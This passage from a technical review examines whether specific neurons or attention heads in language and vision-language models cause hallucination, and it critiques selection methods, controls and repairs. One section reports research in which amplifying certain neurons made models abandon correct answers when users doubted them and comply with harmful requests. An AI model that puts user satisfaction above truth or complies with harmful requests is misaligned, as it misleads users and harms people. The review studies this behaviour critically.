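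| Model | Selected neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 61.7 → 78.4% | 59.4 → 75.5% | 80.9 → 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 61.1 → 81.0% | 52.8 → 69.5% | 57.4 → 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 62.0 → 76.9% | 56.0 → 71.0% | 56.9 → 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 65.2 → 83.6% | 61.8 → 72.0% | 58.2 → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 56.1 → 70.1% | 52.9 → 66.0% | 50.6 → 43.1% |
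| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 68.4 → 82.7% | 66.9 → 74.3% | 69.6 → 96.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 2 in 100,000 is about nine neurons. It is remarkable that so few can predict errors, but this model's classifier did worse than guessing on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

In the training data, the questions that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure subjects than those it always gets right. The neurons might therefore respond to unfamiliar names or to uncertainty, which often precede a false answer without causing it.

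Gao and colleagues also claim that H-Neurons arise during pre-training, before a model learns to follow instructions. They applied each classifier, without retraining it, to the original base model, and it still separated true from false answers better than guessing. In most of the models, instruction tuning had also changed the weights of the H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. These results are decent evidence that the signal exists before instruction tuning, but they don't show when in pre-training it appears. Random neurons would again have been a fairer baseline than guessing, because classifiers that used random neurons also beat guessing in the tuned models.

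### Why an L1 penalty can select either of two neurons

An L1 penalty is good for detecting hallucination, that is, predicting it from some set of neurons. But because the penalty chooses arbitrarily between neurons whose activity is correlated, it is unreliable for localising hallucination, which requires showing that hallucination depends on those neurons in particular.

Take two neurons, A and B, that always have the same value *x*. The classifier's score is θ_A x + θ_B x, so only the sum of the weights matters. Suppose the best sum is 2:

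| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score when x = 3 | L1 penalty, \|θ_A\| + \|θ_B\| | L2 penalty, θ_A² + θ_B² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

All three classifiers make identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so the training objective doesn't favour any of them. Real neurons differ slightly, and if A happens to fit the training answers a little better, the classifier may put all its weight on A. Replacing a few of those answers may shift it to B. An L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights, favours sharing the weight equally. Under either penalty, the weights don't depend on whether A, B or neither of them influences the model's answer.

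### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma-4B, using three sets of factual questions. They proposed five checks for any claim of this kind. The results below are for Gemma:

| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the selected neurons strongly correlated (above 0.7) with unselected ones? | More than 30% are | 19 of 22 |
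| Does resampling the training data give the same neurons? | Overlap below 0.7 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Does an L2 penalty rank the same neurons highest? | Fewer than half | 0–25% |
| Does changing them have more effect than changing random neurons in the same layers? | No threshold | Disputed (see below) |
| Do different sets of questions give the same neurons? | Overlap near zero | 0–0.29 |

The overlap between two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

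Detection replicated successfully on Gemma, though without clearly improving on the original results. The classifiers' ROC-AUC was 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for a set of web questions. Cavus and colleagues describe two of these results as exceeding the original ones, but they compare a gain in ROC-AUC over guessing with a gain in accuracy over random neurons. Among classifiers trained on TriviaQA, the new ones reached accuracies of 71%, 78% and 65% (averaged over true and hallucinated answers), while the original ones reached 77%, 71% and 71%.

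The evidence did not support localising hallucination to these specific neurons. Most of the selected neurons had close substitutes, as in the example of A and B, and the selection changed with the training sample. The comparison with the L2 penalty is harsh, because that penalty spreads weight over 348,160 neurons and its own top ten may be unstable. But the correlations and the resampling support the same conclusion without that comparison.

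In the last check, the neurons selected on biomedical questions and on web questions had none in common, yet each classifier still detected hallucinations on the other set of questions better than chance. This could happen if information about errors is spread over many neurons and each classifier samples a few of them. There is also some common structure, since the neurons selected on TriviaQA and on the biomedical questions had four in common, far more than expected by chance.

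The signal seems to weaken when the tasks differ more. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers for five text models on six kinds of task. The average ROC-AUC was 0.78 on the training task and 0.56 on the others. The tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong answer. It would be surprising if one small set of neurons caused all of these errors.

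### Does changing the neurons change the answers?

A set of neurons could still cause hallucination even if other sets do too. Gao and colleagues tested whether the H-Neurons do so by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise (such as a question about the colour of a cat's feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. These behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, although not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of the truth, and that hallucination is one form of it.

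They describe no control with random neurons, which matters because tripling any set of activations might make a model less careful. The experiment also measured compliance rather than factual errors. Two later studies tested whether factual answers change, and both included a random-neuron control.

Vaddi and Vaddi switched the neurons off in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had no significant effect either. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it.

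Cavus and colleagues did find an effect:

| Accuracy | H-Neurons off | No change | H-Neurons doubled | Random-neuron control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma-4B, biomedical questions | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They interpret the fall in accuracy when the neurons are switched off as confirming the original causal claim. This is hard to accept, because switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. They also test significance against the unchanged model rather than the random-neuron control, although on Gemma switching off random neurons produces a fall more than half as large.

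Accuracy may not be the right measure, though. When labelling answers, Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as incorrect. If they scored the experiment the same way, a model that refused instead of guessing would lose credit for correct guesses and gain none for avoiding false answers. Reporting refusals and false answers separately would show whether this happened. Gao and colleagues also set the strength of the penalty partly so that switching off the selected neurons would preserve accuracy on TriviaQA, whereas Cavus and colleagues used a fixed setting and selected fewer neurons.

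The neurons may still matter despite the small effects. As with VisualScratchpad's features, switching off one neuron may change little if another does the same job. Cavus and colleagues suggest using neurons correlated with the selected ones as a control. Another useful test would be to switch off a whole group of correlated neurons and see whether false answers become less common.

### The closest evidence from questions about images

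There appears to be no published test of H-Neurons on questions about images. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues both used Gemma-3-4B, which accepts images, but they gave it only text.

In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B that respond differently to a word in the question when the thing it names is missing from the picture. For a picture of a dog lying on a bed, they compared each neuron's activation on "bed" with its activation on "meadow" in a question that wrongly suggested a meadow. They repeated this over many such pairs and gave a neuron a high score if its two sets of activations overlapped little. Because they scored each neuron separately, two correlated neurons both get high scores, whereas an L1 penalty would choose arbitrarily between them.

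They took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of nine middle layers, about 0.26% of the total, and changed their activations on the meaningful words of the question:

| Change | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Selected neurons off | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Random neurons off | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
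| Random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |

Switching the selected neurons off made the model accept more things that weren't there. This is causal evidence with a control, but it suggests that these neurons help prevent hallucination rather than cause it. The effect is modest, since the model still got nearly half of the "no" questions wrong when these neurons were twice as active. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the random neurons came from the same layers, which would have been a stricter control.

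Using the same kind of neuron as a detector improved accuracy for some models and reduced it for others. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and replaced the model's answer with "no" whenever the classifier flagged a word as absent from the image, and with "yes" otherwise. On the hardest version of POPE, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 84.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 82.2% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B, but fell from 86.8% to 85.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. With the classifier, all three models missed more of the objects that were present.

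Other work on images attributes hallucination to larger parts of the model. *FADE* (2026) adds up each layer's contribution towards the correct answer and identifies MLP layers 16–22 as the source of language priors that override the image. These layers contributed +8.4 on average in 40 correct answers and −3.5 in 10 wrong ones. The totals for all MLP layers differed much less (+1.7 and −2.0), so the other MLP layers must have offset most of this difference. The contributions also add up to the model's preference for the correct answer, so some component has to score lower when the answer is wrong. The results therefore show where the preference was lost in ten cases, but not that language priors were responsible.

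*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence. It located components involved in hallucination by swapping activations between runs of five models, and reports that suppressing them reduced object hallucination by up to 76% while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. Those components are much larger than single neurons, so the result doesn't support the idea that a few neurons cause hallucination. It does suggest that an intervention can substantially reduce hallucination when it covers enough of the computation.

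## Do particular attention heads cause hallucination?

Attention heads are a plausible cause of hallucination because only they can move information from the visual tokens to the position where the model writes its answer. If a model describes an oven in a kitchen that has none, its heads may have moved too little information from the image or too much from the text. Models also have far fewer heads than neurons. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

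It is therefore practical to test every head in turn, but this reveals surprisingly little. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and stopped one head at a time from reading the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They then blocked many combinations of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

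predicted logit = b + Σ_h θ_h x_h

Here *x_h* is 1 if head *h* can read the image and 0 if it can't, so *θ_h* estimates what the head contributes. In every model, these estimates explained at least 77% of the variation in the logit on average. A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. Restoring image access to a fairly small group of heads recovered most of the answer's logit, but removing the answer required blocking many more heads, so the models seem to have backup heads.

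Other studies attribute a model's behavior to fewer heads. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a handful of heads account for nearly all of the effect when a model locates an object. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found that only two or three of the ten most important heads for locating objects were also among the ten most important for judging spatial relations. Both studies copied a head's output from one run into another, which may change the answer even when removing the head would have no visible effect because a backup takes over. Which heads appear important therefore depends on the task, and probably also on the test.

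### Adding noise and restoring states

Causal tracing is a way to find where visual information enters an answer. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They asked whether a certain object was in a picture, using 500 COCO images that did contain the object, and recorded the probability of "yes" in three runs:

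- The clean run uses the original image.
- The corrupted run uses the same image with random noise added everywhere, which makes "yes" less likely.
- The patched run uses the noisy image, but the researchers replace one internal state with its value from the clean run.

The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that this replacement restores:

RR = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

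If the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.65 (invented numbers), the recovery rate is 0.25/0.50, or 50%.

Li and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for seven groups of tokens, restoring the attention heads' output, the MLP layer's output or the whole hidden state. Restoring attention output had the largest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. Around layer 15, this token's attention to the object's patches and to its name in the question rose sharply. The effect of restoring MLP output moved from the object's visual tokens in early layers to its name in the middle layers, and then to the last token in deep layers. For hidden states, the effect moved from the visual tokens (layers 0–10) to the last token (layers 18–31).

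The end of that shift is guaranteed because the final hidden state at the last token determines the answer, so restoring it always gives a recovery rate of 100%. The attention result is more informative, but Li and colleagues restored all the heads in a layer together, so it can't single out any one head. They also traced correct answers, which shows how evidence normally reaches the answer but not where it gets lost when a model hallucinates.

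Their repair does support the importance of the middle layers. It takes the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the layers with the highest recovery rates and adds them to the outputs of later layers. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 52.8% to 34.6%, while recall of real objects rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%. On the hardest version of POPE, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was only 78.5% when the repair used just the first ten layers, and 80.4% when it used just the last ten. Weighting each layer by its recovery rate mattered much less, as accuracy was still 84.4% without it.

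### Heads that push towards a false premise

To trace individual heads during a hallucination, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes the presence of an object missing from the picture. They measured how strongly a model favoured the hallucinated answer *y_h* over the factual answer *y_f*:

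L = log p(y_h) − log p(y_f)

They also ran the model on the same image with a neutral question, then copied one head's output from that run into the run with the false premise. If L fell, the head had been promoting the hallucination, and if L rose, the head had been suppressing it.

In all five models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the heads driving hallucination had more total influence than the heads resisting it, by an average factor of 1.5. The resisting influence was more concentrated, with the top five heads supplying 27% of it, compared with 14% of the driving influence for the top five driving heads. Switching off the driving heads reduced hallucination on new questions from 28.8% to 22.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.0% to 42.9% for InternVL3-8B. Switching off the resisting heads increased hallucination, and switching off random heads changed it little, averaged over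 five draws.

This is good evidence that these heads contribute to a model answering as if a false premise were true. However, the random heads matched them in number but not in layer. Both groups of heads cluster in the middle and deep layers, so random heads from the whole model may have had less effect simply because many were in other layers.

It is also unclear whether the driving heads are faulty. The two runs differ only in the question, so the method will tend to select heads that carry the question's content. A head that carries "dog" from the question to the answer is useful whenever the picture contains a dog. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that always removing the driving heads would do harm, so their repair removes them only when a probe detects a conflict between text and image. Even with this restriction, accuracy on the neutral questions fell from 63.4% to 56.9% for LLaVA-7B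 and from 73.5% to 68.8% for InternVL3-8B, although it stayed within two percentage points for the other three models.

### From diagnosis to repair in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Captioning prompts only ask for a description, so most hallucinations in captions don't start from a false premise. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) diagnosed this kind of error and developed a repair in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 200 COCO images and labelled every object it mentioned as real or hallucinated. Then they ranked all 1,024 attention heads by how much less they attended to the image around hallucinated words than around real ones.

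This ranking could reflect position in the caption rather than hallucination, because hallucinated objects tend to come later and the image's share of attention tends to fall as the text gets longer, even without hallucination.

Sandhu and colleagues therefore used the ranking only as a shortlist. They ablated heads one at a time, including some that weren't on the shortlist, and measured the change in the log-probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, which were spread over 19 layers. This screen may have missed heads that matter only in combination, given the backups that Kim and colleagues found.

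The repair has two parts. The first is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. The researchers restricted its effect to the 32 heads and trained it to make human captions more likely than the model's own hallucinated ones.

The second part, a "grounding controller", works while the model writes. It calculates *g*, the average share of the 32 heads' attention that falls on the image. If *g* is below 0.08, it changes the logit of every object word *v*:

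logit_v ← logit_v + 10 × (g − 0.08)

With *g* at 0.05, for example, each object word loses 0.3. The maximum penalty is 0.8, which cuts a word's odds against other words by just over half. The controller has no information about which objects are real, so it penalises correct and hallucinated ones alike.

On 400 new images, the results were:

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Average length in words |
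|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Controller only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both the adapter and the controller, recall of real objects fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on short human captions pushed the adapter towards shorter outputs. The controller alone barely changed output length, but its effect on the share of hallucinated mentions was not statistically significant.

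### Two controls, and the effect of naming fewer objects

To check that the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained another adapter in the same way on randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected set. On a separate set of 200 images, 40.0% of this adapter's captions contained a hallucination, no better than the original model, compared with 10.0% for the adapter trained on the selected heads.

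This difference is far too large to come from the sampling of images, so training the selected heads had an effect that training these random heads did not. But the selected heads might just be the ones through which training can shorten captions. Sandhu and colleagues don't report caption lengths for this comparison, so we can't rule that out. The same adapter also scored 10.0% here but 26.5% on the 400 images, which is odd.

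The other control addressed length directly by limiting every version to the same number of tokens:

| Token limit | Original: captions with a hallucination | Original: words | Repaired: captions with a hallucination | Repaired: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

The repaired model did better at every length limit, and its relative advantage grew from 23% to 58%. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that cutting captions off doesn't fully explain the improvement. That is fair, but the repaired captions were still much shorter, so applying the same limit to both models doesn't make their captions equally long.

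Their numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the full repair's improvement shorter captions could explain. Cutting the original model's captions at 64 tokens, which requires no diagnosis of attention heads, lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 37.0% to 28.0%, nearly two thirds of the improvement from the full repair. It also lowered the share of mentions that were hallucinated from 15.6% to 10.7%, about four fifths of the repair's improvement on that measure.

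The captions are closest in length when the repaired model is at 128 tokens (43.7 words) and the original is at 64 (49.5 words). At these settings, 21.5% of the repaired model's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 28.0% of the original's, so some advantage remains. Per object mentioned, however, the rates were 9.2% for the repaired model and 10.7% for the original, whose 95% confidence interval (8.6% to 12.7%) includes the repaired model's rate.

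The repair removed a larger share of hallucinated objects than of real ones. If correct mentions fell in proportion to recall, 100 mentions by the original model (84 correct and 16 hallucinated) became about 76 correct and 8 hallucinated ones. But shortening a caption also removes proportionally more hallucinated objects, because later mentions are less reliable. A fairer test would have the original model write complete captions of about 30 words, then compare its hallucination and recall with the repaired model's. The repair by Li and colleagues shows that a repair doesn't have to reduce recall.

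### How the choice of method changes which heads are found

Researchers select heads in many ways, usually by how much they attend to a relevant part of the image. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested how much the selection method matters in Qwen3-VL-8B. They studied heads that attend to the image region a question refers to, not heads linked to hallucination, but the same problems of selection and control arise in studying both.

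They showed the model strips of six pictures and scored each head by its average attention to the picture in question:

M_h = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{i ∈ Q} Σ_{j ∈ T} A_ij

*A_ij* is the head's attention from token *i* to token *j*, *T* contains the visual tokens of the target picture, and *Q* contains the tokens whose attention they measured. They varied the question, *Q* and the type of picture. The question either gave a position ("the N-th panel from the left") or named an object ("Find the truck."). *Q* was the last token of the prompt, the question tokens or the answer tokens. The pictures were comic panels or COCO photographs. From each of the 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, they kept the 100 highest-scoring heads, about 9% of the total.

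| What changes | Heads still in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Type of picture | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Tokens from which attention is read | 49 (median) |

So a seemingly minor technical choice replaces about half of the heads. Sandhu and colleagues ranked heads by their attention around object words in the answer, and could well have got a different shortlist had they used the prompt instead.

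### Steerability and necessity

Kadir and Sonntag tested each set of heads in two ways. Steerability measures whether redirecting the heads' attention changes the answer. Each test image is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs, and each of four answer options matches one cell. If *c* is the correct option and *d* is a randomly chosen wrong one, the steerability of a set *S* is

CERS(S) = average of [P(c | steer S to the cell of c) − P(c | steer S to the cell of d)]

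To steer the heads, they add 10,000 to the raw attention scores of the tokens in one cell of the image and subtract 10,000 from those of the rest. In an invented example, "truck" is the correct option and "heron" is the wrong one. The probability of "truck" is 0.60 when the heads are steered to the truck and 0.35 when they are steered to the heron. The score for this image is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25.

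Necessity measures how much the answer suffers when the heads can't read the image at all:

NCS(S) = (fall in P(c) on a matched image) − (fall in P(c) on a mismatched image)

The matched image shows the correct object, and the mismatched one shows something that isn't among the options. If blocking the heads lowers P(c) from 0.99 to 0.88 on the matched image and from 0.22 to 0.21 on the mismatched one (these numbers are also invented), the score is 0.11 − 0.01 = 0.10.

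Suppose the steerability of 0.25 is the average over all test images, and that five layer-matched random sets score −0.20, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.60. If we had drawn only the first of these, our heads would appear to win by 0.45. If we had drawn only the last, they would appear to lose by 0.35. Counting how many random sets do at least as well gives a more stable answer:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With *b* = 2 such sets out of *R* = 5, p is 3/6, or 0.5, so nothing suggests that our heads are special.

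The real scores varied even more. Individual layer-matched random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets was significantly more steerable than its 20 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of such heads each compared them with a single random set. The table shows four of the 12 settings, with the average for random sets in brackets:

| How the heads were selected | Steerability | Necessity |
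|---|---|---|
| Named object, question tokens, photographs | 0.148 (0.147) | 0.126 (−0.001) |
| Named object, question tokens, comics | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.116 (0.002) |
| Position, last token, photographs | 0.159 (0.092) | −0.002 (0.000) |
| Position, last token, comics | −0.003 (−0.039) | −0.009 (−0.002) |

Two of the 20 random sets of heads scored at least as high as the heads in the second row, although the average makes the second-row heads seem much more steerable than random ones.

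The steering result may not hold for smaller interventions. Adding 10,000 makes a head attend almost entirely to one cell and ignore the text, which is very different from its normal behaviour. In a pilot experiment, Kadir and Sonntag added and subtracted only 3. The two sets selected with named objects and question tokens scored 0.87 and 0.79, above all five of their random sets. This only weakly suggests the opposite of the main result, because p can't go below 1/6 with five random sets.

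The results for necessity were clearer. The same two sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 layer-matched random sets, and only they remained significant after correction for testing 12 settings. The 100 heads that attended most to images in general scored −0.002, so heavy attention to the image doesn't make a head necessary.

The difference reaches 17 to 19 standard deviations mainly because the random sets differed so little from one another (by about 0.007). Blocking either selected set lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 0.995 to about 0.88. The heads are therefore "necessary" only in the sense that they make a contribution that random heads don't, and the model doesn't fail without them. In a stricter test, Kadir and Sonntag hid only one cell of a grid from the heads. Hiding the correct cell rather than a wrong one lowered the correct answer's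 probability by 0.38 and 0.33 for these two sets, around half as much as greying out the cell itself.

### A place to intervene is not necessarily the cause

The heads that Sandhu and colleagues selected appear to be useful ones to train in LLaVA, but the training control used only one random set of heads. Results from random sets varied enormously in Kadir and Sonntag's steering experiments but hardly at all under masking, and nobody has measured how much they vary in adapter training. A spread as wide as the one for steering would weaken even the conclusion that the selected heads are useful to train. Training 20 adapters on 20 layer-matched random sets would show how wide the spread is.

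Even a perfect control wouldn't show that the heads caused the hallucinations. Suppose the vision encoder mistakes a cupboard for an oven, and the heads correctly pass on what they receive. Training those heads to be more cautious could stop the model from writing "oven", even though the fault is in the encoder. Showing that a model needs certain heads to answer correctly doesn't identify the cause either, because those heads may be working normally when it gives a wrong answer.

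*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that illustrates this gap. Cheng and colleagues split each head's output into a part that comes from the image and a part that comes from text, and estimated whether each part made the next word more or less likely. They regard heads in which the text supports a word and the image opposes it as the hallmark of hallucination. Weakening the text part in these heads, and more mildly in heads with the opposite conflict, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 52.8% to 34.2%, with no loss of recall. But the share still fell to 35.2% when they treated only the heads with the opposite conflict.

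Showing that the selected heads helped cause the oven error would require a test on the caption that contains it. One could keep the words before "oven" fixed and replace the heads' outputs at that point with their outputs for a similar kitchen that the model describes correctly. It would be reasonable to say that these heads helped cause the error if "oven" became much less likely, real objects stayed as likely as before, and replacing the outputs of many random sets of heads, matched by layer, didn't have the same effect.

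## How far can a diagnosis of a single answer be trusted?

Many of the most convincing audits are hand-picked cases, such as the walker, the six-fingered hand and the garbage truck. These cases show what the tools can find, but not how often they work on ordinary errors. Even when a tool points to a cause, the diagnosis may depend on a wrong feature label or on one person's reading of a heat map.

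### How many failures can attribution explain?

The clearest figures come from text-only models. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the output went wrong and for a better token that the model could have written instead. They then explained the difference between the two logits:

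Δ = logit(wrong) − logit(better) = h · (W_wrong − W_better)

Here *h* is the final hidden state and each *W* is a token's row in the output matrix. For the traffic light, this would mean explaining the logit of "green" minus the logit of "red", which leaves out anything that raises both equally. A form of relevance propagation divides Δ among the words of the prompt. Words with positive scores support the wrong token, and words with negative scores support the better one.

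A 0.6-billion-parameter model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas, but it put one after "golden halls". In its heat map, the word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma, though it clearly did in a 4-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's failure underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

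When the heat map didn't explain an error, they built a graph of how relevance passed between hidden states from layer to layer. In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then answer it. After repeating it, the model wrote "First", the opening word of the next instruction in the prompt, instead of starting its answer. The graph showed that support for "First" arrived in layers 18, 20 and 23 and outweighed support for the correct token. This locates the error but adds little beyond the fact that the model preferred "First".

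Most failures never reached this stage. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if the better token put the output back on a correct path and the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1, which means the model favored the wrong token by at least 2.7 to 1.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Suitable for analysis | Explained by heat map or graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | About 18 of 21 |
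| EvalPlus (writing code) | 270 | 19.6% | About 12 of 19 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 91 | 40.7% | About 5 of 16 |
| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% | Most, by heat map alone |

The counts in the last column are approximate because they come from the sample sizes in a check of how well two annotators agreed.

On MATH, roughly two thirds of the suitable failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote 0 after "1.4", although the next digit is 1. A heat map can show which digits mattered, but not how the model computed the power. Tan and colleagues think such errors need to be traced at the level of neurons. Questions that require counting objects or adding prices in an image may well cause the same difficulty.

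If the labelled samples are representative, only about 12–18% of all failures on the first three benchmarks were explained. This is partly because the strict filter excluded many cases, most often because no suitable alternative token could be found. That should be less of a problem for one-word answers about images, where the alternative to "green" is obvious, but it would remain a problem for long captions and written reasoning.

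The graphs seem to have helped explain only a few more failures. The heat map gave no clue in 23 of 57 failures on these three benchmarks, and the table leaves 21 of 56 unexplained even with the graph. The two counts may come from different rounds of labelling.

A deletion test gave a much better result. In 60 failures drawn from all four benchmarks, masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked words always made the model drop the wrong token. A plain gradient method needed 3.7 words and succeeded in 96.7% of cases. The test didn't compare these results with masking random words, and dropping the wrong token doesn't guarantee that the model writes the right one. Still, the contrast with the table indicates that an attribution can find words that an error depends on even when a person looking at the result can't say why the error happened.

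### Which internal signals predict a correct answer?

An answer does not appear to be more trustworthy when the attention map is concentrated on the right object. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, measuring how widely attention was spread over the image patches (its entropy) and how many separate areas of the image received the most attention. Across 3,090 answers, the correlations with correctness were −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas, both indistinguishable from zero.

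They then compared several signals on the hardest version of the yes/no benchmark POPE. The scores are ROC-AUCs, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of attention | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Truth margin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Probe on one layer's hidden state | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
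| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The truth margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit, both read from a layer with the logit lens. It is useful for studying where a correct answer emerges, but it can't flag errors in practice because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer.

Attention does contain some information about whether an answer is correct, though not in a form that a person could see on a heat map. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 of LLaVA's layers reached 0.725. Attention also matters to the computation. Hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

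These results are compatible because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misidentify what it shows. When asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma focused its attention on a single area and wrongly answered "no". The hidden-state probe flagged this answer as unreliable.

The probe's scores of 0.96 and 0.97 are impressive, but I would be cautious about them. Mann and colleagues held out a fifth of the data for testing. If that means 200 of the 1,000 POPE questions, Qwen2-VL, with its accuracy of 87.4%, got only about 25 of them wrong. A simple test would be to reverse the answers the probe flags as wrong. On a yes/no question, the opposite of a wrong answer is the right one, so this should make the model considerably more accurate if the probe is as good as its scores suggest.

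The probe's advantage also shrinks on other tasks. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the probability of the model's answer in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma, the answer's probability was a better guide for general questions about images (0.89 against 0.80) and questions about text in images (0.86 against 0.81). Users therefore have to validate a probe on the kind of question they will use it for.

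Mann and colleagues tested whether a few units carry the signal by training a sparse probe and zeroing the hidden-state entries it relied on most. They call these entries neurons, but they aren't MLP units. In LLaVA, zeroing the top five lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% on 200 questions, while zeroing five random entries didn't change it. In PaliGemma, zeroing about half of the entries at random lowered accuracy by one percentage point. In Qwen2-VL, zeroing 2,000 of the 3,584 entries raised accuracy from 55% to 57%.

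The paper concludes that LLaVA concentrates reliability in a small late circuit, whereas the other two models spread it widely. The evidence for LLaVA is thin, because it rests on a net loss of four answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of removing a single entry, which is at most half a percentage point in the text but an average drop of 30.1% in a figure caption. The Qwen2-VL result is so surprising that it would be worth checking whether the edit changed the model's output probabilities at all.

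Even a perfect predictor of errors wouldn't identify their causes. The probe can flag "green" as probably wrong, but its output would be the same whether the encoder lost the lamp's colour or a later layer didn't use it.

### Errors in automated labels

An audit based on learned features depends on how people interpret those features. Researchers have language models describe the features, as with LLaVA's neurons, and often have them score the descriptions too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined this process on 16,384 autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, using only text.

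Three language models described each feature. Automatic scores then measured how well each description distinguished text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours inspecting features and sorting them into five categories. A classifier then extended each researcher's judgments to the remaining features.

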